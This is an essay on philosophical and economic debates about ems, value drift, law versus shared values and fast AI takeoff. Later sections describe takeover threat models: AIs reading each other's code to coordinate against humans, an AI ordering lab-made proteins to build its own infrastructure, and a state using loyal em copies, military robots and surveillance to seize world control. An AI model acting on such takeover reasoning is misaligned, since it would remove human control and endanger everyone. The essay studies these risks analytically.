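To test Hanson's argument, suppose there is enough hardware to run one em for a thousand years. In a free market, it runs a thousand copies for one year each. Under a law that requires long lives, it runs ten of those copies for a hundred years each. If we count everyone who might have lived, the law makes 990 of them worse off, since each loses a year of life. So the free outcome is Pareto optimal. But so is the outcome under the law, because abolishing it would take 99 years from each of the ten long-lived ems. Pareto optimality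 therefore shows that the law can't benefit everyone, but not that we should prefer the free market to the law.

The example also assumes that never existing is worse for a person than a short life. Philosophers disagree about this, since someone who never exists can't be deprived of anything.

Shulman's simpler objection was that possible people can't take part in deals made now. He also reminded Hanson of his complaint in the earlier post that morality requires great sacrifices for animals, future generations and other groups with little power, while deals between existing people favour those who already have power. Shulman argued that if Hanson preferred deals for that reason, he could hardly include people who don't exist when doing so would help his case.

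Hanson answered that no ems exist today either, and that anyone now able to save some capital would "benefit enormously" if em growth went unrestrained. This meets Shulman's objection, but Hanson had first defended short em lives by appealing to what the ems would choose, and he was now appealing to the benefit for today's savers. The second defence does not cover people without savings, and it works only if a huge population of poor ems keeps respecting the savers' property.

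### Our own era as the strange one

In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), Hanson argued that a great many of our attitudes are luxuries, including our horror at short lives. He took the name from Aboriginal stories of a time that set the values and laws of later society, and he thought our distant descendants would see our time in a similar way.

Hanson began by arguing that economic growth must eventually slow down. If income per person doubled just once a century, it would be about 10^3000 times larger after a million years, and our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms from which to produce it. Population can then catch up with the economy. Most people in rich countries now have few children, but groups such as the Hutterites, a religious community with large families, grow much faster. Unless a strong central power prevents it, such groups will eventually outgrow the economy, and most people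 will live near subsistence. Hanson said they would still be "basically happy", but he didn't argue for this in the essay.

Hanson argued that these descendants would have more in common with our hunting ancestors than with us. Like those hunters, they would live in scattered cultures that change slowly, and would behave in ways that suit their circumstances. The hunters held plenty of false beliefs, but these rarely did them much harm. Hanson called our own era the most "consistently and consequentially deluded and unadaptive" of all, because we act on false beliefs and on values that don't help us survive and reproduce.

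Hanson gave several causes for this. Wealth protects people from the results of their mistakes. Change has been so fast that almost anything seems possible. We also evolved to show off our loyalty and kindness when times are good, because allies made in good times help in bad ones. By our ancestors' standards, times are now always good. Hanson explained our heavy spending on medicine that doesn't make us healthier as one such way to show that we care. Professional writers and storytellers, who are far more skilled than anyone in an ancestral band, also shape our ideals by telling us what we like to hear.

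The essay makes it harder to assume that early twenty-first-century values should be the standard for the rest of time. If we hold some of them only because we are rich and surrounded by good stories, descendants without them may not have lost anything that was ever central to human life. Yudkowsky could accept part of this, since CEV was meant to use what people would want if they knew more, and knowing more would presumably correct false beliefs about medicine.

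But Hanson moved easily between false beliefs, such as a mistaken belief that a treatment works, and unadaptive values. A wish to have two children and learn the violin, when one could have raised eight children, fails only by the standard of reproduction. Unless we already care about leaving as many descendants as possible, we have no reason to give up a value just because it is unadaptive. We do have reason to expect that it will disappear, which is what worried Yudkowsky.

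One reader also doubted that everyone will be free to reproduce. The reader argued that whoever is in charge might restrict reproduction wherever it caused trouble, so parts of the universe could stay rich. Hanson had allowed for this by making an exception for central control. He ended by stressing that much might depend on a few choices in our time, because our delusions might lead us to do something wonderful or horrible that would permanently change the options of everyone after us. Fifteen years later, in *Dreamtime Drift*, he said he hadn't thought enough about how painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be.

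### Law in place of shared values

The ancients in "Two Visions of Heritage" need their neighbours to respect their property, but not to share their values. Hanson developed this idea in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), which began with him asking his law and economics students what sort of robots they would like in future. Most wanted robots that were weak, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. When he asked what should happen if he chose to become a robot, they said he should lose all human privileges. He was happier with the answers of two dozen experts at a workshop after that year's Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Most of them would accept capable, high-status robots, but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought they too had missed the main point.

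If you had to leave your country and choose another, you would want friends there, well-paid work, cheap goods and safety from thieves and murderers. If you were retiring, the work would matter less, but the rest would matter just as much. You probably wouldn't choose a country by how its people answered a survey about their values.

Hanson's first case covered a period when robots are not vastly more capable than we are. He argued that we should want them to be as able as possible, so that we gain from trading with them, and to accept the same law for settling disputes. Their tastes would matter a little. Robots that loved hiking might crowd our trails, while robots that liked our food might encourage more shops to sell it. If they could vote, we might also worry about their politics. But he thought that if they got what they wanted mainly through trade, we shouldn't care much what they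 wanted.

In the second case, robots far surpass us and we have little to sell, so we would be like retired people living on savings in a foreign country. If the robots kept the peace with us through the same law they used among themselves, our "retirement income" could still buy us a comfortable place to watch whatever they did.

In *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, the blogger Katja Grace distinguished two ways of sharing values. Two people who each want food for themselves share a value in one sense, but neither feeds the other. The people Hanson was criticizing wanted an AI that shared our values in the other sense, so that it would care about our getting food. Grace agreed that this would be far better in principle than trade, because a whole world economy devoted to pleasing you is better than one you have to buy things from.

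Grace nevertheless expected law to matter more in practice, because outsiders can check whether someone obeys a rule much more easily than they can check his motives. We can find out, with difficulty, whether a company gives its workers proper toilet breaks, but it is nearly impossible to find out whether its policy on breaks is the best one by some agreed set of values. An AI cleverer than we are would be harder still to judge, since we couldn't predict what a well-meaning one would do. Its programmer might know its values, but everyone else would have to trust the programmer. One of Hanson's readers asked why, if we can build robots to value obeying the law, we shouldn't give them our other values as well. Grace would answer that we may try, but we will have trouble telling whether we succeeded. She thought values may matter most, however, if an AI is so powerful that nobody but its maker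 ever has a say.

### Why the strong would keep the law

Many of Hanson's readers cared less about trade than about whether robots would kill everyone. He replied the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, starting with a passage from his 1994 article, which says that short people could rise up tonight and kill all the tall people. They don't, partly because some of their best friends are tall and partly because blond people might be next. Similarly, the rest of us could agree to rob or kill all retired people, but we don't.

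Hanson's explanation was that such an agreement is hard to organize and makes the next one easier, so everyone who joins has more reason to fear becoming a later victim. Suppose that a hundred groups each own 1% of the world's wealth. If 99 of them rob the last, each becomes about 1% richer. The robbery isn't worth it if it also raises each group's chance of losing everything later by more than about one percentage point. This deterrent weakens as the victims' share grows. If fifty groups rob the other fifty, each robber doubles its wealth, and only an added risk above 50% would deter it. Humans might therefore, oddly, be safer with a tiny share of the future's wealth than with half of it.

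Hanson's reassurance applied only if robots were well integrated into society and became more powerful gradually and peacefully, respecting the law at each step. For this reason he had argued in 1994 against segregating uploads or treating them as property. One reader objected that genocide has not been rare in the past two centuries. Hanson could answer, as he had said himself, that violence is more common between separated groups, but his reassurance would then depend on whether people and robots lived as one society.

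Grace tested the argument more carefully in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. She described law as an agreement among a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to break the agreement has to recruit a majority, measured by power, without alerting the people who would punish him, and persuade his recruits that they won't be the next victims. Neither difficulty depends on the parties being human. But people may also leave pensioners alone because they feel sorry for them, and an AI might not, so the safety of pensioners is weak evidence that law protects them. Grace thought the treatment of criminals and hated minorities was a better test. Her impression was that law usually protects even these groups to some extent, though she said she hadn't looked into it much.

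She also saw that a clear line between humans and robots would be dangerous. If every robot expects the others to side against humans, it is easy to recruit robots to a coalition against them. If no other line is as obvious, no robot needs to fear that the coalition will turn on it next. She therefore wanted the same law to apply to everyone, and many kinds of robots and part-humans to exist between the two groups. She accepted that law can't restrain an agent more powerful than the rest of the world combined, because such an agent doesn't need allies to prevail.

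Yudkowsky thought the agreement could fail even without such an agent. On the same day as "Two Visions of Heritage", Hanson argued in another post that economists understand well enough how completely selfish creatures can cooperate, and that such creatures would need only somewhat more policing. Yudkowsky replied that AIs could inspect their advisers' source code and easily coordinate to cut humans out of their legal systems. In the example of the hundred groups, fear of being robbed next deters the robbers. That risk would fall to almost nothing if each could read the others' code and confirm that they would stop after robbing humans.

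In a later exchange, Yudkowsky described this as a balance of power among superintelligences that doesn't include us. Someone objected that prosecutors and defence lawyers also have more to do with one another than with the citizens they represent, yet the legal system mostly works. The reply was that lawyers would be worse off without the rest of humanity and wouldn't want to exterminate it anyway. The second reason attributes the lawyers' good behaviour to their values, which law was supposed to make less important.

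Another LessWrong commenter defended law as the work of millions of people over more than a thousand years, tested every day on people with very different values. He thought no philosophy invented from scratch could compete with it. A critic answered that restraining the weak is easier than restraining the strong, and that civilian control of an army is a closer comparison. Coups have become rarer in developed countries, but the critic credited this more to changes in ideology and technology than to law. The army comparison fits Hanson's later period, when robots far surpass us, but it fits poorly in the earlier period, when both sides are still roughly equal.

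Trade doesn't guarantee our safety either. According to David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but the theory assumes that each party keeps what it owns. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, a much later essay, Yudkowsky pointed out that Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land, but the Europeans valued the land more than the trade. If a human earns $100 a year from a plot on which an AI could earn $10,000, the AI would rather have the plot, and it will pay rent only if something stops it from taking the land.

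In episode 44 of AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI safety, the legal scholar Peter Salib argued that AIs would be less likely to attack humanity and try to take over if they could make contracts, own property and sue people. Hanson had made a similar proposal for uploads in 1994, when he suggested letting them lend and sell through the same institutions as everyone else.

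## Does the record of human change make further change acceptable?

Law and trade might protect us from neighbours who want different things, but they don't stop anyone's values from changing. In a late 2010 blog post about Ben Goertzel, Hanson argued more briefly that such changes are acceptable because our own values differ from our ancestors' and that seems fine to us. Vladimir Nesov criticized both men for this argument on LessWrong. The three men's posts all appeared within two weeks.

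### Goertzel on the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel published *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* on 29 October 2010, and the IEET (Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies) also carried the full text. In 2008, the Singularity Institute and his company Novamente had funded the start of OpenCog, his open-source project to build a general AI. He also held the title of Director of Research at the institute for a while, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. He wrote the essay after sympathizers of the institute filled the comments on one of his posts about his AI work. Many hoped that OpenCog would fail, because they thought that building an AI without a proof of its safety amounted to killing everyone.

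Goertzel called this belief the Scary Idea. He said he had never seen a clear argument for it, so he put one together from four claims:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human value is complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon diverge until it had little respect for ours.
- Once AI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself very fast, and humans will have little hope of stopping it.
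- Such a rise will probably end badly for us unless it starts from a provably Friendly design.

He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible but agreed much less with the rest. In a brief reply on fragility, he called human value "fairly robust" because it has "evolved and morphed over time", already exists in several forms and will probably keep evolving along with AI.

"Robust" could mean that values are hard to lose, so that people go on caring about their children and friends whatever else changes, or that values tolerate variation, so that a society with somewhat different ones is still a good society. A long history of change is poor evidence that values are hard to lose, but it is better evidence that variation is tolerable if we find something worthwhile in most of the many societies on record. None of those societies, however, could reshape the world as thoroughly as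 the AI in Yudkowsky's argument, and that power is why he expected small differences to matter.

Goertzel wanted to study the ethics of AI by experiment. Researchers would first build simple systems, such as artificial toddlers and video game characters, and watch how they behaved. Humanity could then decide what to do next, such as going ahead, pausing, or building an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. He thought human value was too fuzzy and changeable to write down as a precise goal, and expected an AI to learn it best by dealing with people. He hoped the human race would continue for as long as some people wanted to stay human, and he worried a good deal about malicious people getting hold of early AIs.

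### Hanson's remark and the sentences around it

Hanson's reply, *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, is mostly about forecasts. He doubted that an unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. Even if one could, he thought its creators were very unlikely to have constrained it with a provably friendly design, especially if they were a small, secretive team.

He then agreed with more of the Scary Idea than Goertzel had. He expected economic growth to speed up suddenly and most future intelligence to run on machines. He thought it "inevitable" that uncontrolled evolution in a competitive world would produce creatures whose values differ from ours and who behave in ways we dislike. In that sense, he wrote, a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI was likely, but he saw little point any time soon in trying to coordinate to prevent it.

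He said only then that, like Goertzel, he found it "ok (if not ideal)" for later generations to have different values from ours, just as ours differ from those of earlier generations. He added that the risks of attempting a world government soon in order to prevent this "seem worse overall".

Read with that sentence, "ok" seems to be partly a judgement about policy. A patient may call a bad knee "ok" because surgery isn't worth the risk, while still agreeing that a good knee would be better. Hanson's "not ideal" and his prediction of behaviour we dislike both suggest that he saw some loss. But the comparison with our ancestors is a reason to think that the loss itself is tolerable, however easy or hard it would be to prevent.

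### The parity argument

Neither Hanson nor Goertzel set the comparison out as a formal argument. It can be reconstructed like this:

1. Our ancestors' values differed from ours, and nobody chose or directed the change.
2. That change was acceptable.
3. The changes that ems or AI bring will be no worse in kind.
4. If one change was acceptable, then another that is no worse in kind is acceptable too.
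5. So it is acceptable for our descendants' values to differ from ours.

The argument appeals to consistency. Someone who is horrified by the values of future ems, but untroubled by how far our own values have moved from those of medieval peasants, needs to explain the difference. Pointing out that ems will be machines isn't enough by itself, since an em begins as a copy of a human mind.

One weakness of this argument is that we judge past change by the values it gave us. A devout villager of 1400 who could see a modern city might regard most of the changes since then as a disaster. We therefore don't know whether past change was acceptable by the standards of the people who came before it. Using the standards of the people who came after doesn't help, because nearly every change would pass, including changes we would fight to prevent.

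The record also covers only minds of one design. Customs, religions and laws have changed enormously since the invention of farming, but the human brain has hardly changed. Each new child had the same hunger, affection and fear of death, which limited how far culture could drift. Ems could escape this limit if their makers learned to edit them, and an AI written from scratch would never have had it. History alone therefore can't support the claim that future change will be no worse in kind.

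### Nesov's "Value Deathism"

Nesov accepted the comparison between past and future change but drew the opposite conclusion. In "Value Deathism", he quoted Goertzel and Hanson, including Hanson's sentence about world government, and argued that any change in the values of future agents, sudden or gradual, means that the future won't be optimized for our values and so will be far worse than it could have been. He thought sudden change looks more serious only because we find it easier to dismiss gradual change as business as usual, though the end result may be the same. On this view, slow drift among ordinary humans is also a loss, and its similarity to future change is a reason to worry about both.

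His title refers to "deathism", a word that LessWrong readers used for the belief that death is good. Nesov thought this belief arose because people are convinced that they can't avoid death, but also find it terrible. To relieve the tension, some decide that death isn't real, because there is an afterlife. Others decide that it is desirable, perhaps because it gives life meaning. But whether we can avoid something and whether it is bad are separate questions. Nesov thought that people who called value drift acceptable were making the same mistake. He admitted that it might be impossible to prevent, but insisted that it is "NOT OK to lose the Future".

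The comparison fits Goertzel better than Hanson. Goertzel ended his essay by calling AI nearly inevitable and telling readers to "accept the risk, embrace the thrill". But he was not a deathist in the ordinary sense. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), a debate on AI, begins with a list of points on which the two seemed to agree, and the first is that involuntary death is bad and that the right technology could avoid it. Hanson called drift inevitable but never called it good, and he gave a separate reason for not resisting it.

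Even where the comparison fits, it only suggests how someone might have come to accept drift and doesn't show that he is wrong. One commenter pointed out that "not ok" and "business as usual" are both value judgements, and asked why Nesov dismissed one and called the other courageous.

Hanson could accept everything Nesov said about the loss and still reject world government as the remedy. Suppose, as an invented example, that a future which keeps our values is worth 100 and one that drifts is worth 40. An attempt at world government might succeed and keep our values, fail harmlessly and leave them to drift, or turn into a permanent tyranny worth 0. If the chances are 10%, 60% and 30%, the attempt is worth 34 on average, so it is better to accept the drift. If they are 30%, 60% and 10%, the attempt is worth 54 and is the better choice.

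### How much is lost, and by whose measure

red75 (2010), in *What does it mean to optimize future?*, tried to state Nesov's claim precisely, and a commenter there offered a clearer version. Let *U* be the utility function that describes everything we care about now. Then the claim is

*U(future in which our descendants keep U) ≫ U(future in which their values drift)*

where ≫ means "astronomically greater than". The same *U* appears on both sides, so nobody has to compare our satisfaction with that of our descendants.

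Part of this follows from the definitions. If one group picks the best available future according to *U*, another group with the same options can't do better by that measure. But descendants who kept all our values and added only a harmless new one might do almost as well as we would. To show that they would do "astronomically worse", Nesov needed something like Yudkowsky's fragility argument, which his short post didn't supply.

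red75 raised another difficulty. A function that gives a number to each state of the world doesn't yet tell us which sequence of states is best. Suppose that a paperclip machine gets no credit for more than fifty clips. It can earn the top score by making fifty at once and shutting down, or by taking as long as possible over the same fifty. The utility function alone doesn't settle which it should do. Someone who cares about the future may likewise care about how it comes about, for example whether the people living then chose it for themselves. red75 concluded that optimizing the future needn't mean maximizing a fixed function that we know in advance.

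### Twenty generations

Nesov's point about gradual change is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that each generation keeps 95% of the values of the one before and replaces the rest with something its parents would have found worthless. After twenty generations, or about five hundred years, the share that remains is

*0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36*

Humanity could lose 64% of its values over many generations without any parent seeing more than a 5% difference. If an AI discarded 64% of them in one afternoon, we would call it a catastrophe, even though the result would be the same.

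Slow change is still better for the twenty generations during which it happens. If a generation's worth to us equals the share of our values it keeps, those generations add up to about 12.2 under gradual change, but only 7.2 if the whole loss comes at the start. This difference matters a lot to someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries, but hardly at all to Nesov, who was thinking of the entire future. If another ten thousand generations each keep 36% of our values, they add about 3,600 in either case. Slow change also gives people more time to notice it and resist, although a change of 5% per generation may be too small to alarm anyone.

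The model can't be right for everything people value. If each generation kept 95% of the previous generation's values, only about one part in a billion would remain after the roughly four hundred generations since farming began. But we can still recognize the grief, friendship and love of children in very old stories. Some values must change much more slowly than others, probably because human biology helps to hold them in place.

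The outcome also depends on which values disappear. Suppose that three values are each indispensable, as Yudkowsky suggested for sympathy, boredom and consciousness, and that each has an independent 5% chance of being lost in every generation. Each value then has about a 36% chance of surviving twenty generations, but the chance that all three survive is 0.36³, or about 5%. The typical outcome of this kind of drift would therefore be much worse than the 36% figure implies.

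### What changed in the past, and why

Several commenters on Nesov's post thought that he and his opponents were talking about different things. One distinguished the values of modern, educated Westerners from a core shared by every civilization so far. The core would include the ideas that it's wrong to stab someone who has just saved your life and that it would be a shame to pave the universe with paperclips. The commenter thought Yudkowsky wanted to protect the core, while Goertzel and Hanson were relaxed about changes to the opinions of one time and place.

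This would explain why both sides found their own view obvious, but it weakens the parity argument. If only the outer layer has changed, history contains no example of losing the core, so we can't cite it as evidence that such a loss would be acceptable. The core may also be too thin to help much. The commenter admitted that neither set was precise enough to explain to a computer. Human societies have included Aztec priests who tortured children to please a rain god, and a future could preserve whatever we share with them and still be very bad.

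Another commenter thought that our values are better than our ancestors' because we know more. People once condemned lending money at interest, but they might change their minds if they could see how well loans work in a modern economy. In Yudkowsky's terms, this would be a change in instrumental values, because the ancestors wanted a fair and prosperous community and were wrong about what lending would do to it.

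A commenter on *What's your p weird*, a later LessWrong post, applied this idea to prejudice. In his example, someone who regards another race as subhuman meets some of its members, likes them and begins to value their flourishing. He counted this as an instrumental change too, arguing that new facts can't alter what a rational agent values as an end in itself. He therefore favoured locking in human values as soon as superintelligent AI arrives, and expected a well-aligned AI to do so on its own initiative.

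This example is less clear than the one about lending. The man may always have cared about people and only now realize who counts as one, or he may have begun to care about strangers for their own sake. Others can't easily tell which, and he may not know himself. A lock-in would be disastrous if its designers recorded the prejudice as a terminal value. And if the commenter is right that most moral progress was instrumental, history again gives us little reason to accept changes in terminal values.

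Some past changes had nothing to do with better information. One LessWrong reader pointed out that rulers have stirred up jingoism to keep power, and suspected that employers had taught us to value professional success beyond the money and the enjoyment of the work. Competition has also changed the world in ways nobody chose. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the rise of agriculture as an example, and uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition produces an outcome almost nobody would have chosen. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, warned against assuming that evolution tends towards better forms of life. He thought it might keep producing complex and intelligent organization while gradually eliminating much that we care about.

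The premise that past change was acceptable seems true of some changes, such as lending at interest, which supports Hanson's case, but false of others, such as war fever. If competition among ems causes most future change, as Hanson expected, that change is best compared with past changes that competition caused, not with those that people made because they had learned something.

### People who want their values to change

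One of Nesov's readers granted that value drift is, literally speaking, bad, but said that his own values include a wish to update them. If he lived to see the future, he would want its decisions made by people who had looked at what it was like and thought about it. He didn't see why this should change just because he might be dead by then.

Nesov could accept most of this. If I want my opinions on music to develop as I hear more of it, new opinions formed that way fulfil my wishes. I would still object to a drug that made me love advertising jingles. Another commenter similarly distinguished changing one's values from extending them to new situations, guided by deeper ones. A third thought this too restrictive and wanted people to be as free to revise their deepest values as their deepest beliefs, even if nobody yet knows how to describe such revision mathematically.

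The best example in the thread was puberty. A commenter told Nesov that Azathoth, the blogs' nickname for evolution, had already killed him once by making him value sex, and asked whether he was so much worse off that he would remove this value if he could. Most adults wouldn't, though many ten-year-olds would be disgusted by the prospect of acquiring it. If Nesov's argument applies to any change in values, it seems to imply that a child should resist growing up.

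Children usually want to grow up, and expect to become more like the adults they admire. Puberty changes some of their values but leaves most of the others in place. If it regularly ended people's affection for their parents and friends, we would probably treat it as a disease, even if the patients said afterwards that they felt fine. Puberty therefore shows that an unchosen change can be harmless, but not that such changes usually are.

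We can add endorsement to the calculation about twenty generations. Suppose each generation still changes 5% of its values, but the previous generation would have approved of some of those changes if it had known more. Then only the remaining changes count as losses.

| Share of each change that the previous generation would endorse | Loss per generation | What remains after twenty generations |
|---|---|---|
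| None | 5% | about 36% |
| Four fifths | 1% | about 82% |
| All | 0% | 100% |

Behaviour could be identical in all three cases. A historian who recorded only what people cared about in each century would find the same amount of change in each case, and couldn't tell from that record whether anything had been lost.

The approval has to come from the earlier generation, because people nearly always approve of the values they already have. For example, trustees who have come to love their charity's building will be pleased when it becomes a museum. Even if each generation endorses the changes its children make, grandparents might still be appalled by their grandchildren. The table treats approval as if it carried over from step to step, and it may not.

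People can also think badly about their values and get stuck. In the comments on *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, a later Alignment Forum post, one participant saw little evidence that permanent backsliding would be common in a rich and secure world. He considered whether communist China changed course only because it was failing to solve basic practical problems. If so, a society without such problems might never correct itself, but he didn't find much support for this explanation. No society has yet been rich enough to survive every mistake, so there are few examples either way.

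### Wanting what we can't have

A commenter rejected Nesov's claim that feasibility has no bearing on value. The commenter asked him to imagine someone whose terminal value is squaring the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Mathematicians have proved this impossible, so the commenter thought the person should stop trying, and should even stop wanting to.

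Giving up the attempt is clearly sensible, but giving up the wish is sensible only if the wish does some harm, such as making the person miserable. Someone who has lost the use of his legs may be wise to stop thinking about walking, but he isn't mistaken to say he would rather walk. If a treatment appears, he will have a reason to try it, whereas someone who has persuaded himself that walking is worthless won't. This supports Nesov, because nobody knew in 2010 whether value drift was preventable.

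Another reader mocked the argument as "ruler-of-the-universe deathism". He said he would like to be undisputed ruler of the universe but didn't try, because he thought success very unlikely and the attempt counter-productive. He asked whether that was defeatist. He had a point, since we don't normally mourn every wonderful thing we can't have, and measuring our losses against an impossible ideal gives us little guidance. Nesov needed to show that keeping our values is more like curing a disease, which is worth attempting, than like ruling the universe.

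A third reader thought that "ok" describes a state of mind. He argued that people need to be at peace with the world as it is, and that if they can't get there by changing the world, they will change how they think about it. He still ranked futures with our values above those without. Hanson could have said the same, in which case he and Nesov would disagree only about tone and world government.

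### Fragility between humans

Nesov's argument creates a problem if we apply it consistently, because living people have different values from one another as well as from their descendants. In "An Even Deeper Atheism" (2024), Carlsmith asked what happens if value is fragile in general, not only when an AI gets human values slightly wrong.

He based the general claim on a version of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Two sets of values can lead to the same choices in all familiar cases and still lead to completely different ones when a powerful agent searches every possible arrangement of matter for the best one. Carlsmith illustrated this with an example from Scott Alexander. Several train lines in the San Francisco area share track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which one you take on that stretch. After that, the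 Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, which are far apart.

People with different moralities may act alike in ordinary life but very differently with great power. A classical utilitarian wants to maximize happiness and minimize suffering, while a negative utilitarian cares only about reducing suffering. They might give to the same charities all their lives. With unlimited power, the first would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty. Carlsmith also had friends who saw nothing wrong with repeating a perfect experience forever, or with happy lives inside a simulation. By the standards of Yudkowsky's fragility essay, these friends would destroy nearly all value if they still held such views after reflection.

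The same reasoning could lead us to distrust our own future selves. If reading a book or falling in love shifts someone's values slightly, the only safe ruler of the universe would be the person he was the day before. Carlsmith didn't attribute this view to Yudkowsky or hold it himself. He thought a great many people would produce a future far better than paperclips, but he wanted those who worry about AI to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to humans.

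One possible answer is that humans would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith called this a convenient assumption that nobody had yet defended. He later distinguished two claims that people often conflate. The first is that slightly different values, pursued to the extreme, lead to very different worlds, and the second is that people with slightly different temperaments and opinions would end up with different values after reflection. If the first is true and the second false, human disagreements might do little harm in the long run, provided people reflect before anyone acts with great power.

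Another answer is that no human has ever had the power the argument assumes. We live safely among people with different values partly because nobody can impose theirs on everyone else. Carlsmith therefore thought the problem might be as much about the balance of power as about values. The same point applies to the parity argument. Past drift may have seemed harmless because no generation could optimize the whole world for what it wanted, so we can't infer from the record what would happen if one could.

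A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that ordinary population growth also fills the world with people who don't share our values. Each newcomer reduces our share of power, but few of us would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. He thought that an argument against AI that also condemned population growth must contain a mistake. He conceded that adding AIs might go badly if they were warlike or formed a natural coalition against humans. His example works because newcomers trade and invent things, and because none of them can take everything. It is therefore evidence against the general fragility of value only if power stays divided.

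In *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value*, an essay written with Anthropic's AI Claude, Stafiniak (2026) tried to turn Carlsmith's problem into a refutation of the claim that value is fragile. If human values converge after enough reflection, then people who start as far apart as Aztec priests and modern Scandinavians end up in the same place, so a very wide range of starting points must lead there, and value isn't fragile. If they don't converge, there is no single set of human values for an AI to miss, and only a political conflict between groups remains.

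Neither half of the dilemma quite works. Even if a wide range of human starting points led to the same values, a small error in those final values might still ruin everything, a possibility that Carlsmith's distinction leaves open. The convergence might also depend on having a human brain. And if human values don't converge, an AI can still miss all of them, because people who disagree about what they want can agree on what they don't want.

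Stafiniak thought the greater danger was lock-in, where a powerful system makes a stable but monstrous set of values permanent. On his account, the Aztec priests' values were not at all fragile, because their whole society supported them and would have corrected small deviations. This is a problem for Nesov, because if it is always a loss when descendants abandon their ancestors' values, then the priests would have had the same reason to freeze theirs, and so would the slaveholders of 1800. A commenter had made a similar complaint in 2010, saying that intelligent life would be doomed if all of it cared so much about preserving its own values.

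Nesov could reply that the priests' success would have been a loss by our values, the only ones we can judge by. This reply is consistent, but it gives the priests no reason to stop and doesn't help people who must share a world with others who reason the same way. Hanson's argument, by contrast, permits too much. If change is acceptable whenever it resembles earlier change, a slow return to slavery would be acceptable, since values have moved in that direction before.

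## Would one AI or one group gain the power to fix everyone's values?

No past generation had the power to settle what everyone after it would want. Hanson thought ems and AIs would lack this power too, because many firms and countries would share the technology and keep one another in check. An AI with strange values would then be just one of many participants in the economy. Yudkowsky expected one AI to become able to overrule everyone else, which would make any mistake in its values permanent. Their debate about how innovations spread was therefore also about how much a single machine's values could matter.

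### How far one project could get ahead

Yudkowsky and Hanson both expected growth to become very fast, so their disagreement wasn't only about speed. According to a summary quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, Yudkowsky expected a foom to take weeks or hours and to lead quickly to technology that would take humans decades to develop.

In *Life's Story Continues*, Yudkowsky explained why he expected such a break with the past. He argued that changes to the process of improvement itself have been rare in the history of life. His best example was sex, which let evolution combine genes from different lines. Most other advances gave the same process new things to find. He asked readers to imagine adding many more changes to the process itself, given that history had reached its present pace with so few.

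Hanson thought the size of a leader's advantage depends mainly on whether others can copy the leader. Chimpanzees couldn't copy whatever made humans successful, so humans displaced their rivals. Farmers and industrialists had neighbours who could copy them, so their leads were much smaller.

Yudkowsky objected that a human can't install a better brain algorithm, even if someone publishes it. That explains how AIs could get ahead of humans, but not how one AI could get far ahead of the others. Hanson then asked why one AI's discoveries wouldn't soon spread to other AIs, and why even an unfriendly AI wouldn't use them to trade. To pull far ahead, the leading AI would have to keep its discoveries secret or use them before anyone else could.

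They also disagreed about how much growth a takeover would need. Hanson guessed more than twenty orders of magnitude within a week, which is about sixty doublings, or roughly one every three hours. He was measuring total capacity to do things, something like economic output, and by that measure an AI that started out less capable than one person had to overtake billions of people. Yudkowsky instead expected it to take some years to bring an AI to the critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of growth to reach nanotechnology, and further growth after that.

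Yudkowsky argued that an AI's rise was more likely to take weeks than decades. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 steps in a week and about 10^19 in a century. He saw no reason why the number of steps an AI needs should fall in that fairly narrow range, so he expected the rise to take less than a week or more than a century. If it took more than a century, a faster AI would get there first. He admitted that this version of the argument was naive. It counts only computing steps, but an AI might also have to wait for experiments, factories and shipments.

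An audience member at a 2011 debate raised this problem, saying that to win a war a machine would have to dig mines and build tank factories, however quickly it thought. Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to predict how proteins fold could email a DNA sequence to a commercial laboratory and have the proteins within 72 hours. It could then build its own infrastructure without using ours. His argument assumes that the AI could design a working technology largely by thinking, without years of failed prototypes.

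### Shulman's loyal ems

Shulman described a third possibility, in which a group of people uses ems to take over the world and imposes its values on everyone else. This would not require an AI to rewrite itself. He set out the scenario in comments on "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson's post of 22 November 2008, and in two guest posts published that day and the next.

In Shulman's version, a leading country with a large share of the world's computers develops ems in a secret government project. It scans only a few people, chosen for intelligence, expertise and loyalty. It then tests their copies' loyalty exhaustively, sometimes destroying a copy in the process. Some copies take control of military robots, others watch the human population, and the rest work on better ems. The state no longer has to fear a revolt, and a foreign attack would still mean nuclear war. The ems run so fast that they complete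 billions of person-years of research in a short time, and the state then extends its control to the rest of the planet.

To prevent value drift, the copies regularly go back to saved states, and earlier versions test how learning has affected later ones. The result is a singleton with the values of the national project. Shulman thought social democrats, libertarians or utilitarians might also create one, to disarm dictatorships and prevent a wasteful race for resources in space. If they published the technology instead, they would give worse people the same chance.

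Shulman also used a small model to show how the project could pull ahead. Let *s* be the researcher-years already spent on improving ems, *h* the amount of computer hardware, and *e* the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

*ds/dt = h × e(s)*

because the ems do the research that makes ems cheaper. Suppose that a project starts with 100,000 researcher-years of knowledge and 1,000 units of hardware, each running ten ems. Its 10,000 ems add 10% to its knowledge in the first year. If efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge, both double about every seven years. Now suppose that the government hands over its server farms and the project has 100,000 units. The doubling time falls to about 25 days.

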